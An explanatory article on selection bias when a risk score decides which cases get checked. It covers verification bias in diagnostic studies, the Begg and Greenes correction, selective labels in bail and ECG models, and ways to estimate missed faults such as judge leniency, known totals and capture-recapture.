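# Selection bias when a risk prediction decides what gets checked

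## Risk scores, checking rules and the cases nobody checks

Selection bias arises when the cases somebody examines differ systematically from the cases they want to draw conclusions about. One form occurs when a risk prediction determines which cases get examined. For example, a health department inspects the restaurants with the worst predicted hygiene, and a doctor orders an invasive test for patients whose first test looked alarming. Software teams rerun the tests most likely to fail, and AI developers read the transcripts that a classifier has scored as suspicious. They all learn a lot about the cases with the highest predicted risk and very little about the rest. If they then use the results of these checks to evaluate the prediction, they are evaluating it on cases selected for their high predicted risk.

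A "fault" here means whatever a check looks for, such as a disease, a rodent infestation, undeclared income, a failing test or an AI incident. A "miss" is a fault in a case that nobody checked. Real checks also fail to detect some faults in the cases they cover. The US Internal Revenue Service (IRS), for instance, adjusts its statistics for misreporting that audits have trouble finding, as Henderson, Chugg and colleagues (2022) note in *Integrating Reward Maximization and Population Estimation*. That is a separate problem, and the effect of selection is easier to see if we assume that a check always finds a fault when there is one.

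### The forecast and the rule

Choosing what to check involves two steps, which people often treat as one. The impact projection is a forecast of which cases could contain a fault and how likely each is to contain one. The selection policy is the rule that uses this forecast and a budget to choose which cases to check. Together they make up the selector.

Software testing shows the steps fairly clearly. After a programmer changes some code, the team reruns existing tests to check whether the change broke anything, but large projects have too many tests to rerun them all every time. *Regression Test Selection for Updated Capability Modules in Compositional ML Systems* (2026) describes two approaches. A "safe" technique traces dependences through the source code to find every test whose behaviour the edit could affect. Learned selectors instead estimate the probability that each test will fail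 and use those estimates to choose which tests to run within a set limit. The dependence analysis covers the "could" in the definition of an impact projection, and the failure probabilities cover the "how likely", but someone still has to decide how many tests to run.

In *Machine Learning for Environmental Monitoring*, a study of water-pollution inspections in the United States, Hino, Benami and Brooks (2018) separated predicting risk from deciding which facilities to inspect. They predicted each facility's chance of failing an inspection, then proposed several ways to allocate inspections using those predictions, allowing for institutional constraints and for facilities that might game the system. The same predictions can support many policies, of which checking the highest scores first is only the most obvious.

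The rule for choosing which venues to inspect can matter as much as the risk forecast. In *Continuous Risk-Based Scheduling for Food Safety Inspection*, Bhat, Zhu and Gupta (2026) tested two rules on 7,953 past food inspections in Santa Clara County, California, both based on a venue's last inspection score. One rule ranked venues by the points they had lost, giving those points less weight as the inspection aged, and sent inspectors to the top 30%. The other sent inspectors to every venue that had scored below 90 out of 100. The ranking caught 49% of the major violations. The threshold selected 36% of venues and caught 65% of the major violations, which is also more per visit, but it took longer to reach them (312 days on average, against 261). Which rule is better depends on what the county wants, and the comparison is weak evidence of how well anyone had forecast risk.

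In a case from the same county, it is hard to say whether the forecast or the threshold for a visit failed. Bhat and colleagues looked at eight restaurants that officials had closed for vermin, none of which the ranking score had flagged beforehand. Their last inspection scores ranged from 72 to 91. Even the lowest score produced a projected risk below the threshold, and no setting of the formula would have lifted the eight above it without adding too many of the county's other venues to the queue. The forecast may be at fault, since an old inspection score doesn't reflect a new infestation, or the threshold may be. Eight closures are a case study and not a sample, but the difficulty is general. Faults that the forecast rated as unlikely and faults that the rule passed over are both missing from the inspection list, so the list can't be used to tell them apart.

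### Precision, recall and prevalence

Suppose the selector picks 1,000 of 10,000 cases to check and leaves the other 9,000 unchecked. The checks find 90 faults.

Precision is the share of checked cases that turn out to contain a fault, here 90 / 1,000, or 9%. Inspectors usually speak of a hit rate, and doctors of positive predictive value. Recall, which medicine calls sensitivity, is the share of all faults that the checks find:

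recall = 90 / (90 + misses)

Prevalence is the share of all cases that contain a fault, found or not, which is (90 + misses) / 10,000. Recall and prevalence both depend on the number of misses, which is not in the records. Each of the three scenarios below could have produced these records.

| | World A | World B | World C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faults found in the 1,000 checked cases | 90 | 90 | 90 |
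| Precision | 9% | 9% | 9% |
| Faults in the 9,000 unchecked cases (misses) | 9 | 90 | 270 |
| Fault rate among unchecked cases | 0.1% | 1% | 3% |
| Prevalence | 0.99% | 1.8% | 3.6% |
| Recall | 91% | 50% | 25% |
| Faults that 1,000 random checks would find, on average | 10 | 18 | 36 |

The selector catches nearly all faults in world A but misses three out of four in world C. The checked cases are identical in all three worlds, so no analysis of those files alone can distinguish between the worlds.

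The records also fit possibilities beyond world C. If the unchecked cases held 810 faults, their fault rate would be 9%, the same as among the checked cases, and recall would be 10%, which is what the team would expect from checking 1,000 cases at random. The records therefore do not establish that the selector does better than random selection. Someone who knows the field may find 810 misses absurd, and may be right, but that judgement rests on knowledge from outside the records. *Hidden Tails* (2026) makes the same point about severe losses: under selective observation, the recorded outcomes are compatible with a range of population risks.

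Applying the 9% fault rate among checked cases to all 10,000 cases gives 900 faults, which is nine times the true number in world A and two and a half times the true number in world C. The selector was supposed to pick the worst cases, and the better it did so, the more this method overestimates. Overall accuracy doesn't help either, because in world A a person who declared all 10,000 cases free of faults without checking any would be right 99% of the time and would find no faults.

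Bhat and colleagues could report their ranking's recall, the share of all violations it caught (49%), only because the county had also inspected the venues the ranking would have skipped. Most people who use a score or rule to choose what to check have no results for the cases they skip.

Precision is safer if the score alone decides which cases get checked. In medical testing, the same condition makes predictive values computed from the checked patients alone unbiased, as Alonzo (2014) explains in *Verification Bias*, a review of the statistics of such testing. If doctors also use other information about the patient to decide whom to check, the predictive value of the test shifts, according to *Verification problems in diagnostic accuracy studies*. If the score had flagged 2,000 cases and inspectors had visited the 1,000 that looked worst to them, 9% would be the precision of score and inspectors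 combined, and the precision of the score alone could well be lower. The figure also depends on the present budget. If the team doubled the number of checks, the next 1,000 cases down the list would probably yield fewer faults than the first 1,000.

### Why people select by risk anyway

Checks cost money, and some medical tests hurt the patient. The US Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) and its state partners inspect less than 1% of the workplaces they oversee, according to The Regulatory Review's *Making Workplaces Safer Through Machine Learning* (2024). In medicine, the definitive test may be a biopsy or a catheter in the heart, which few doctors would order for people who seem well. An agency that can make 1,000 visits has good reason to make them where it expects to find problems. In the three worlds above, 1,000 directed checks found 90 faults, while 1,000 random checks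 would have found between 10 and 36.

Field results are consistent with this. *Machine-learned epidemiology* describes FINDER, a system that calculates what share of a restaurant's visitors later searched the web for terms that suggest food poisoning. Health departments in Las Vegas and Chicago used it to direct inspections. Bhat and colleagues report that inspectors found 52.3% of the restaurants it flagged to be unsafe, compared with 22.7% on routine inspections.

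The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) case is more instructive because the people involved worried about selection bias from the start. Researchers worked with the agency to build a model that predicts where inspections of hazardous-waste sites would uncover severe violations. From past records, they estimated that the model would raise the hit rate by 46%. But those records covered only about 2% of sites, and the researchers conceded in *Can Machine Learning Improve the Environment?* that they did not know whether the estimate applied to the full population. According to the E&E Lab, the University of Chicago group behind the model, the regulators were not convinced either. The lab therefore proposed that the model and the agency each choose their top facilities and that inspectors visit both sets. In preliminary results from the University of Chicago (2019), the detection rate was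 22% for the agency's choices and 40% for the model's. The researchers' later summary puts the improvement at 79%.

That is strong evidence about where to send inspectors, much stronger than the estimate from records. But it is evidence about precision, and a higher hit rate doesn't show how many violators were on neither list.

An agency must also choose what to forecast. OSHA tends to prioritise workplaces with high injury rates in the past, but researchers writing in The Regulatory Review argue that these need not be the most dangerous workplaces today. They estimate that OSHA could have prevented up to twice as many injuries on the same budget by targeting either the workplaces predicted to have the most injuries at the time of the visit or those predicted to improve most after one. The second approach requires forecasting the effect of a check, which differs from the chance that the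 check finds a fault. An agency that switched to it might therefore prevent more harm while finding faults in a smaller share of its checks.

### Finding faults and counting them

Checking the cases most likely to have faults works well for finding them, but estimating how many faults there are requires a sample that represents all the cases, including the thousands that are probably fine.

The IRS, which worked with Henderson and colleagues on the data, runs two separate audit programmes. Operational audits are meant to collect unpaid tax, so they go mostly to returns that a scoring system rates as likely to need a significant correction. Research audits cover a stratified random sample of about 15,000 returns a year. The agency groups taxpayers by income and claimed credits, draws returns at random within each group, and examines them almost line by line. It uses this sample to estimate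 the tax gap, the difference between what people owe and what they pay, which Henderson and colleagues cite as $441 billion. The agency does not use operational audits to estimate the part of the gap that comes from individuals misreporting their income. It also trains the scoring system on the research audits, not the operational ones.

Random audits fall on many people who have done nothing wrong and miss areas of known non-compliance, and Henderson and colleagues report pressure to cut the programme. They also ask whether one set of audits could serve both purposes. If the agency dropped the random audits and kept only the risk-selected ones, it could not go on publishing a tax gap as before, because, like the team with 90 faults, it would not know how much it was missing in the cases it did not check.

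### From work-up bias to selective labels

Medical researchers described the problem first. In 1978, Ransohoff and Feinstein wrote about what became known as work-up bias, a "work-up" being the series of examinations that follows a suspicion. When patients who look ill are more likely to get the definitive test, a study of only the patients who got it can misjudge how accurate the earlier test was. Begg and Greenes described the same error as verification bias in 1983 and published a correction for it. Alonzo uses the two names interchangeably. In *Understanding the Direction of Bias in Studies of Diagnostic Test Accuracy*, Kohn, Carpenter and Newman sort the biases of such studies into five groups and call this one "partial verification bias".

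In machine learning, Lakkaraju and colleagues named this problem in *The Selective Labels Problem* (2017), with bail decisions as their main example. A label is the true outcome that a model should learn to predict, and labels are selective when an earlier human decision determined which of them could be observed. D'Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, gives an example from his student days, when he advised a company on automating small loans. He could test the model's decisions to refuse loans that the loan officers had made, because repayment records existed, but he couldn't test its decisions to approve loans that the officers had refused.

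Schubert, Håkansson and Obermeyer (2026), in *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels*, cite the papers of 1978, 1983 and 2017 together and treat the medical and machine-learning problems as closely related. The emphasis differs in that verification bias concerns the accuracy of a test whose own result influenced who got the definitive check, while selective labels can come from any earlier decision, whether or not the model under study influenced it. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) reports that selective labels arise wherever an institution screens people in or out.

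Cases in both fields are harder when the person deciding knew something that was not recorded. A loan officer may have disliked an applicant's answers, or a doctor may have noticed how a patient was breathing. If that knowledge influenced which cases were checked, a checked case and an unchecked case with identical records can differ in their chance of a fault.

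## How checking only high-risk cases distorts measured accuracy

Suppose 1,000 patients take a cheap first test for a disease, and 200 test positive. Doctors send all of them for the definitive test, which finds the disease in 120. The other 800 patients test negative. Doctors send only 80 of them for the definitive test, which finds the disease in 4. Medical papers call patients who had the definitive test "verified".

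| | Verified, diseased | Verified, healthy | Not verified | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test positive | 120 | 80 | 0 | 200 |
| Test negative | 4 | 76 | 720 | 800 |

Sensitivity, or recall, is the share of diseased patients who test positive, and specificity is the share of healthy patients who test negative. If a researcher uses only the verified patients, the test appears to have a sensitivity of 120 / 124, or 97%, and a specificity of 76 / 156, or 49%.

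But the 80 verified negatives come from a group of 800. If the other 720 have the disease at the same rate, 1 in 20, then 40 of the 800 are diseased and 760 are healthy. Sensitivity is then 120 / 160, or 75%, and specificity is 760 / 840, or about 90%. The test misses a quarter of diseased patients and wrongly flags about a tenth of healthy ones, nearly the opposite of what the verified cases alone suggested.

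### Where the error comes from

Write TP and FN for the numbers of diseased patients who test positive and negative, and TN and FP for the numbers of healthy patients who test negative and positive. Doctors verify a fraction v₊ of the positives and v₋ of the negatives. If their choice within each group has nothing to do with the disease, the verified patients include on average v₊ × TP of the diseased positives, v₋ × FN of the diseased negatives, and so on. Dividing one by the other gives

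measured TP / FN = (v₊ / v₋) × true TP / FN

measured TN / FP = (v₋ / v₊) × true TN / FP

In the example, v₊ is 1 and v₋ is 0.1, so the first ratio is ten times too large and the second is ten times too small. The true ratio of TP to FN is 120 to 40, or 3, but the measured ratio is 30, which corresponds to a sensitivity of 97%.

The distortion depends on v₊ / v₋, not on how many patients doctors verify overall. Verifying half of the positives and 5% of the negatives would produce the same error. If doctors verify no negatives, measured sensitivity is 100% for any test, even one that assigns results at random. The predictive values are not distorted because each is calculated from patients with the same test result, so the fraction verified cancels out. In the example, 60% of positives are diseased and 95% of negatives are healthy, both before and after scaling up.

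The error can also go in the opposite direction. *Adjusting for Partial Verification or Workup Bias in Meta-Analyses of Diagnostic Accuracy* (de Groot, Dendukuri and colleagues, 2012) pooled 17 studies of a laboratory test for HER-2, a receptor found in some aggressive breast cancers. The test gives a score from 0 to 3+, and doctors often send patients with an ambiguous 2+ for a more expensive definitive test. In one study, 2+ cases made up 87.5% of the patients, compared with an estimated 11% in representative samples. When 2+ counts as a positive result, these extra cases make sensitivity too high and specificity too low. When only 3+ counts as positive, the same cases are extra negatives and make sensitivity too low. The direction of the error can therefore change with the threshold.

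Researchers have often overlooked this distortion. *Bayesian Methods for Medical Test Accuracy* cites an older review in which 31 of 33 studies of tests for coronary artery disease had verification bias.

### The Begg and Greenes correction

The scaling-up in the example is Begg and Greenes's correction. Let N₊ and N₋ be the numbers of all patients who test positive and negative, verified or not. Let p₊ and p₋ be the shares of verified patients in each group who have the disease. Then, in the form that Arifin and Yusof (2025) set out in *Correcting for partial verification bias in diagnostic accuracy studies*,

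sensitivity = N₊p₊ / (N₊p₊ + N₋p₋)

specificity = N₋(1 − p₋) / (N₊(1 − p₊) + N₋(1 − p₋))

With N₊ = 200, p₊ = 0.6, N₋ = 800 and p₋ = 0.05, these give the 75% and 90% above. In *Anticipating missing reference standard data when planning diagnostic accuracy studies*, Naaktgeboren, de Groot and colleagues (2016) describe the same calculation as multiplying each cell of the table by the inverse of its probability of verification. Here, each verified positive counts once and each verified negative ten times.

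The correction is valid only if, among patients with the same recorded result, who gets verified does not depend on who has the disease. In symbols,

P(disease | result, verified) = P(disease | result)

Statisticians call outcomes "missing at random" when doctors decide whom to check using only what is in the record. The name is a little misleading, because those decisions can be deliberate. If doctors choose partly by age and the record includes age, a researcher can estimate the disease rate separately for younger and older patients and then combine the estimates.

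Arifin and Yusof apply the correction to 2,688 patients who had a heart scan for coronary artery disease. The definitive test was angiography, an invasive examination of the arteries. Doctors sent 427 of the 1,423 patients with a positive scan for angiography, but only 44 of the 1,265 with a negative one. Among the patients who had angiography, the scan had a sensitivity of 97.5% and a specificity of 14.4%. The correction changes these to 81.9% and 59.2%. The 95% confidence interval for the uncorrected sensitivity runs from 95.3% to 99.7%, which excludes the corrected value. Collecting more patients in the same way would narrow this interval without removing the bias.

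### What the doctor saw but did not record

The doctor in the first example may have chosen which 80 negatives to test for a reason that is not in the files. If she picked patients who looked short of breath, they are more likely to be ill than the 720 she sent home, so multiplying their disease rate by 800 overstates the number of diseased negatives. If the definitive test was risky and she spared patients who seemed too frail for it, the 720 could be sicker than the 80. This table uses invented numbers of unverified patients with the disease, but the records would be the same in all three rows.

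| How the doctor chose the 80 | Diseased among the 720 unverified | True sensitivity | True specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Picked those who looked ill | 8 | 91% | 91% |
| Chose without regard to disease | 36 | 75% | 90% |
| Spared the frail | 72 | 61% | 90% |

The formula gives a sensitivity of 75% and a specificity of 90% in every row. In the first row, the corrected sensitivity is too low, and the uncorrected 97% is closer to the truth. In the last row, the corrected sensitivity is still too high. Specificity hardly changes because a few dozen patients make little difference to a group of more than 700 healthy ones, but sensitivity changes a lot because the same few dozen are a large share of all patients with the disease.

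The negative predictive value is no longer reliable either. It is 95% among the verified negatives, but among all 800 negatives it would be 98.5% in the first row and 90.5% in the last.

Recording the shortness of breath would help only if the doctor had also verified some negatives who weren't short of breath. Otherwise, the researcher has no disease rate to scale up for that group. The researcher also can't tell from the files whether something went unrecorded. *Verification problems in diagnostic accuracy studies* notes that all corrections that rely on recorded information assume nothing relevant is missing, and that researchers cannot test this assumption with the data at hand.

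For the heart scans, Arifin and Yusof also fitted a model that allows verification to depend on the disease itself. Sensitivity fell to 71.2% and specificity rose to 64.4%. The share of positive scans that were correct, which the basic correction leaves unchanged, rose from 46% to 66%. Which set of figures is closer to the truth depends on why doctors sent some patients for angiography and not others. Statisticians can limit the possible error when unrecorded information influenced that choice, but their methods also need assumptions.

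### Why a handful of verified negatives can decide the result

Even when the assumption holds, the correction can be very imprecise. In the first example, it depends heavily on the 4 diseased patients among the 80 verified negatives, each of whom stands for ten in the corrected count. Corrected sensitivity would have been 86% if there had been 2 such patients and 67% if there had been 6. The 95% confidence interval for a rate of 4 in 80 runs from about 1.4% to 12.3%, which gives a range for sensitivity of 55% to 92%.

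In *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate*, Cronin and Vickers (2008) simulated a screening programme to measure how large this distortion can get. The simulation had 5,000 people, about 10% of them diseased, and the diseased people tended to have higher test results. They measured accuracy by the area under the curve (AUC), the chance that a randomly chosen diseased person scores higher than a randomly chosen healthy one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. The AUC was 0.750 when everyone's disease status was known.

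They then hid the disease status of about 90% of the people. The chance of verification depended only on the test result, rising from 0.6% in the lowest tenth of results to 34% in the highest, so the assumption behind the correction was guaranteed to hold. They repeated this step five times on the same 5,000 people, and the corrected AUCs were 0.690, 0.852, 0.550, 0.812 and 0.790. A second correction method, which did not group the test results into tenths, gave AUCs from 0.546 to 0.857. Someone who saw only one of these studies could have concluded that the test was nearly worthless or that it was very good.

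Of the 2,500 people with results below the median, 99 had the disease. Each repetition verified between 40 and 65 of the 2,500 and found between 0 and 4 of the 99. The AUC depends on how low those few people's results were as well as on how many were found. In the lowest tenth, about 3 of the 500 people get verified. The corrected estimate for that tenth is zero diseased people if none of the 3 has the disease and about 170 if one does, although the whole simulated population has only about 500. This may be why two repetitions that each found 2 diseased people below the median produced AUCs as different as 0.690 and 0.550.

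In 2,000 further simulations, the corrected AUC averaged 0.758, close to the true value. But the middle 95% of the results ranged from 0.577 to 0.860, and the 95% confidence intervals contained the true value only 77% of the time. Cronin and Vickers estimate that a study of 5,000 people verified this way is about as precise as a fully verified study of 100.

Verifying more people does not necessarily solve the problem. In one variation, Cronin and Vickers verified 60% of the population but almost nobody in the lowest three tenths of scores, and the results ranged from 0.552 to 0.819. When they verified only 10%, spread fairly evenly across all test results, the range was 0.677 to 0.820. About 500 well-spread verifications therefore gave a narrower range of results than 3,000 concentrated on people with higher scores.

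Published studies have the same weakness. One study of a virus test for cervical cancer verified 122 of 435 women, found no disease among the verified negatives, and reported 100% sensitivity after correction. Cronin and Vickers calculate that one diseased woman among those negatives would have cut the figure to 70%. Another study reported an AUC of 0.86 for a blood test for prostate cancer in men under 60. One cancer among the roughly 2,300 men with the lowest readings would have reduced it to about 0.78. Cronin and Vickers estimate that this group contained well over 100 cancers, based on a trial that took biopsies regardless of the blood test result. By contrast, a heart-scan study had 32 diseased patients among its verified negatives, and its sensitivity estimate of 65% was fairly stable. Changing the 32 to 25 or 40 would have moved it by only three points.

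Resampling the verified patients, a common way to get a confidence interval, doesn't help when a study found no disease among those who tested negative, because no resample will contain such a case either. The direct remedy is to verify more randomly chosen patients who tested negative, which in medicine can mean an invasive procedure for people with no sign of disease.

Some researchers use an easier check for the negatives instead. *Verification problems in diagnostic accuracy studies* describes a study of a simple arm-extension test for elbow fractures. Patients with a positive result had an X-ray. Those with a negative result were supposed to get a phone call after 7 to 10 days, and an X-ray only if their answers gave cause for concern. The study combined the results of both checks as if they were equally accurate. But 181 patients with a negative result had an X-ray anyway. Extrapolating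 from them to all patients with a negative result gave a negative predictive value below the 97% needed to rule out fractures, so the phone calls had apparently missed some. That estimate could be too low if staff chose to X-ray the elbows that looked worst.

### Heart-attack prediction from electrocardiograms

So far, selection has distorted only the test's measured accuracy, not the test itself. When developers train a model on verified patients, selection can also change what the model learns. Schubert and colleagues studied this with electrocardiograms (ECGs), recordings of the heart's electrical activity. Their target was acute coronary syndrome, a sudden reduction in blood flow to the heart. It includes heart attacks, many of which leave clear signs on an ECG, and unstable angina, which can occur with a normal ECG.

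Schubert and colleagues took their main data from the emergency department of an urban hospital in the United States. In 2,437 visits, doctors had sent the patient for cardiac catheterisation within ten days. In another 65,854 visits, the patient had neither catheterisation nor a stress test. The researchers trained three models on the catheterised patients to predict who would need a stent or bypass surgery. The models did well among those patients, with AUCs from 0.740 to 0.770. The state of the untested patients' arteries was unknown, so the researchers checked whether the models predicted who had a major cardiac event within 30 days. The AUCs were 0.381 to 0.478, which means that patients the models rated as riskier tended to have fewer events.

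Schubert and colleagues' proposed explanation is that doctors also consider symptoms and blood tests, which the models aren't given. Suppose 50 of 1,000 patients with a normal ECG have a form of the disease that the ECG doesn't show, and symptoms lead doctors to test 30 of those 50 but only 38 of the 950 healthy patients. Then 30 of the 68 tested patients, or 44%, have the disease. Suppose also that doctors test nearly everyone with an alarming ECG, and that 35% of these patients have the disease. A model trained only on tested patients will correctly learn that, among them, a normal ECG goes with a higher risk (44% against 35%). But only 20 of the 932 untested patients with a normal ECG, about 2%, have the disease, so the model's ranking is badly wrong for them.

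If that is right, models should do better when trained to predict a disease that shows up on the ECG. Schubert and colleagues tested this with 17,958 ECGs from patients in Chongqing, China, who had angiography. They trained separate models for different forms of the disease and applied them to the untested American patients. The models for heart attacks still had AUCs of 0.680 to 0.709. The model for unstable angina had an AUC of 0.310. Among the tenth of patients it scored lowest, 34.3% had cardiac events, compared with 5.7% of the tenth it scored highest. A model for all forms together had an AUC of 0.517, close to chance.

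These results fit the explanation but don't isolate it. A cardiac event within 30 days is a rough stand-in for missed disease, as Schubert and colleagues acknowledge, since many missed cases cause no event and many events have other causes. The three American models were also scored against a different outcome in each group, so the fall in AUC reflects more than the change of patients. Even with cardiac events as the outcome in both groups, the angina model ranked catheterised patients backwards (AUC 0.402). This may be simply because patients with a heart attack count as negatives for unstable angina in the Chongqing data, so a model can learn to give alarming ECGs a low angina score. The American models don't have this problem, so their reversal is better evidence.

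Schubert and colleagues' simulation shows that the mechanism can work on its own. They made 70% of disease cases invisible to the model and let testing depend partly on a clinical sign that the model could not see. The model's AUC among untested patients was 0.378. They then weighted the tested patients to resemble the untested ones, as in counting each verified negative ten times. Weights calculated from the model's own input left the AUC at 0.378. Weights that also used the hidden sign raised it to 0.638, but calculating them requires a record of that sign. Training only on the visible form of the disease, without weights, also gave an AUC of 0.638, but this requires labels that separate visible cases from invisible ones.

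## Estimating misses from records already collected

A team that has checked 1,000 of 10,000 cases and found 90 faults may be unable to check more, because its budget is spent or the remaining cases are too old. Without assumptions about the other 9,000 cases, the team can say only that they contain between 0 and 9,000 faults. Recall then lies between about 1% (90 / 9,090) and 100%, and prevalence between 0.9% and 90.9%. More records of the same kind would not narrow these worst-case bounds. A team that had checked 100,000 of a million cases and found 9,000 faults would get the same bounds.

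Any narrower estimate needs a fact or an assumption from outside the records. Begg and Greenes assume that unchecked cases resemble checked ones with the same record. Some alternatives still work when that assumption is false.

### Judges who release more defendants than others

Bail decisions offer one way to learn about unchecked cases. A judge decides whether a defendant waits for trial at home or in jail, and New York law requires judges to consider only whether the defendant will return to court. The court can observe this only for defendants it releases, so they are the checked cases, and a failure to appear is the fault. Unlike inspectors, who check the cases with the highest predicted risk, judges try to release the defendants with the lowest risk.

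*The Selective Labels Problem* proposed a method called contraction, which relies on some judges releasing more people than others. Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues applied it in *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (2017) to records of 758,027 people arrested in New York City between 2008 and 2013. They trained a model on released defendants to predict who would fail to appear, then sorted the judges into five groups by leniency. The most lenient group released 82.9% of defendants and the next group 76.3%. Which judge hears a case depends largely on who is working that day, so the groups' defendants should be similar on average within the same courthouse, month and day of the week.

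Suppose each of these two groups of judges hears the cases of 1,000 defendants. The lenient judges release 829, and the records show which of them failed to appear. The researchers remove the 66 with the highest predicted risk, as if a judge had jailed them. That leaves 763, the number the stricter judges released, and the researchers compare failures to appear in the two sets of 763. They don't need to know what a jailed defendant would have done, because they only remove people whom a judge had released.

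By jailing those extra 66 per 1,000, the stricter judges had 9.9% fewer failures to appear than the lenient ones. The model would have achieved a 20.1% reduction with the same number of extra jailings, or matched the judges' 9.9% with only 28 extra jailings per 1,000. Across all four stricter groups, the model needed on average about half as many extra jailings as the judges for the same reduction.

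This directly measures the lenient judges and the model combined, because the lenient judges had already jailed 171 of the 1,000. If those judges were unusually good at spotting danger that the files don't show, the result would make the model look better than it is. Kleinberg and colleagues tested for this by training a model only on people the lenient judges had released and applying it to people the stricter judges had released. If the lenient judges had this skill, the model would predict too few failures in the second group. Its predictions closely matched the actual rates, which is good evidence that the lenient judges had no special skill, but the test would not detect a skill that all the judges shared.

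Contraction can evaluate only rules that release fewer people than the most lenient judges do. An inspection agency can therefore use its records to learn what it would have lost by checking fewer cases, but not what it would have gained by checking more.

Random assignment can also give a minimum number of missed faults. Suppose the 10,000 cases went at random to two inspectors, 5,000 each. One checked 800 cases and found 60 faults, and the other checked 200 and found 30. Apart from chance, the second inspector's cases should also have contained at least 60 faults, so she missed at least 30. The total is then at least 120, and recall is at most 90 / 120, or 75%. The lower limit on recall stays at about 1%, because the first inspector left 4,200 cases unchecked, which could all have faults.

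The bail records narrow the range more, because the most lenient judges released so many people. Judges as a whole released 73.6% of defendants, so the outcomes of the other 26.4% are unknown. For the most lenient group of judges, only 17.1% are unknown. If that group's defendants are typical, the worst-case range for the overall failure rate is 17.1 percentage points wide instead of 26.4.

Economists call differences in leniency an instrument if they change who gets checked but have no other effect on the outcome. *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (2023) describes contraction as a heuristic and cites later work that uses instruments to bound how well a given risk score performs.

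An instrument is little help with cases that every decider treats the same way. For example, some defendants are ineligible for bail, so no judge releases them. For such cases, De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova (2018), in *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency*, proposed trusting the deciders. If experts almost never select a certain kind of case, the method records the outcome they evidently expected as the true one.

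They tried it on calls to a child-maltreatment hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where staff decide which calls to investigate. They treated a call as harmless if its estimated chance of being investigated was below 5%. This made little difference to measured performance, probably because few calls fell below that threshold. They also tested a partly artificial version of the data, in which they made every confident rejection correct. There, a model trained only on investigated calls did badly on the rejected ones, and adding the presumed outcomes to the training data corrected this.

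That may be a reasonable way to train a model, but it can't be used to count misses, because it assumes that the cases everyone ignores contain none. If the staff all overlook the same kind of case, the method copies that error into the data. De-Arteaga and colleagues left the problem of shared misconceptions to future work.

Decision-makers' own forecasts can also determine whether an outcome is ever known. *Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes* (2026) studies patients after cardiac arrest, and for some of them nobody ever learns whether they could have recovered. It uses standard accuracy measures where the outcome is certain, and experts' guesses about what would have happened where it is not. Separating the two groups at least shows how much of the evaluation depends on guesses.

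### A known total

Suppose we estimate from outside data that the 10,000 cases contain 150 faults. The checks found 90, so there were 60 misses, and recall is 60%. This calculation doesn't depend on why each case was checked.

However, any error in the total causes an equally large error in the estimated number of misses. If the true total is 120, an outside figure of 150 is 25% too high, but it doubles the estimate from 30 misses to 60. The total must also refer to the same kind of fault, in the same population and period. Many published totals leave out the faults that nobody detected.

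A total doesn't show which unchecked cases contain the faults. *Domain Constraints Improve Risk Prediction When Outcome Data Is Missing* (Balachandar, Garg and Pierson, 2024) combines a known total with a model of who gets tested. In the model, a person's risk depends on recorded features and on something unrecorded, such as how ill she looks. Her chance of being tested rises with that risk, but can also depend on other factors, such as unequal access to doctors.

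The known total is their "prevalence constraint". They add an "expertise constraint", the assumption that at least one recorded feature affects testing only through risk. For cancer, they give height as an example. If taller women are tested more often, and doctors consider height only as a sign of risk, then taller women, including those who weren't tested, probably have a higher risk. This inference fails if height affects testing in some other way.

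The researchers applied the model to 54,746 younger women in the UK Biobank, a large store of health and genetic data. Over ten years, 51% of the women had a mammogram, and 3% of those tested were diagnosed with breast cancer. The researchers set the overall rate at 2%, based on published statistics. The tested women account for about 1.5 of those 2 percentage points. That leaves roughly half a point for the untested 49%, so about 1% of untested women would have had breast cancer. But if the 3% was rounded down from 3.4%, the rate among the untested would be nearer 0.5%.

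Without the known total, the model's estimated risk of breast cancer rose with age and then fell, which contradicts medical evidence. The UK invites women for routine mammograms from the age of 50, so women who have one earlier often have a particular reason, and their high cancer rate inflated the model's estimates for other young women. Holding the total at its known value kept the model from applying that high rate to everyone.

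Balachandar and colleagues could check some of the predictions for untested women because some of these women returned for a later visit. Among those who returned, 4.1% of the fifth with the highest predicted risk had cancer in the follow-up period, compared with 1.6% of the fifth with the lowest. The AUC was 0.63, the same as among tested women. This is better evidence than most studies of selective labels have, though the women who returned may differ from those who didn't. It supports the ranking of women by risk more than it supports the 2% total. In simulations, both constraints generally made estimates more precise and accurate, but the researchers generated the data from the model itself, so its assumptions were true in those data.

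### A second source of reports

If nobody knows the total number of faults, a second source of information about them can sometimes provide an estimate. Ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by catching some, marking and releasing them, and checking how many fish in a later catch are marked. The same calculation, called capture-recapture, works for faults.

Suppose 20 faults in the 10,000 cases came to light independently of the checks, for example through customer complaints or, at an AI developer, reports from employees. The checks had found 12 of these 20. If the 20 are typical of all faults, the checks find 12 / 20, or 60%, of faults in general. The 90 faults they found are then 60% of the total:

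total = 90 × 20 / 12 = 150

This gives 60 misses. The reports have already revealed 8 of them, and neither source has noticed the other 52.

The calculation requires that a fault found by the checks is as likely to be reported as any other fault. The checks don't need to be a random sample, and they can be as selective as the team likes if every fault is equally likely to be reported.

In practice, checks and reports often pick up the same conspicuous faults. A filthy kitchen attracts complaints and also gets a high risk score. In the invented example below, checks and reports are independent within each type of fault, but both are more likely to pick up conspicuous faults.

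| | Conspicuous faults | Hidden faults | All faults |
|---|---|---|---|
| True number | 75 | 175 | 250 |
| Found by checks | 55 | 35 | 90 |
| Reported independently | 15 | 5 | 20 |
| In both sources | 11 | 1 | 12 |

The last column contains the same 90, 20 and 12 as before, so the formula again gives 150 faults in total and 60 misses. But there are 250 faults and 160 misses, so recall is 36%, not 60%. The formula overestimates recall because the reports mostly concern faults that the checks are good at finding.

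If the team had recorded which faults were conspicuous, it could apply the formula to each type separately. That gives 55 × 15 / 11 = 75 conspicuous faults and 35 × 5 / 1 = 175 hidden ones, which is correct. But the estimate for hidden faults depends on a single fault that appears in both sources. With two such faults the estimate would be about 88, and with none the formula would give no finite answer. The estimates also leave out faults that neither source can detect, however the team divides the records.

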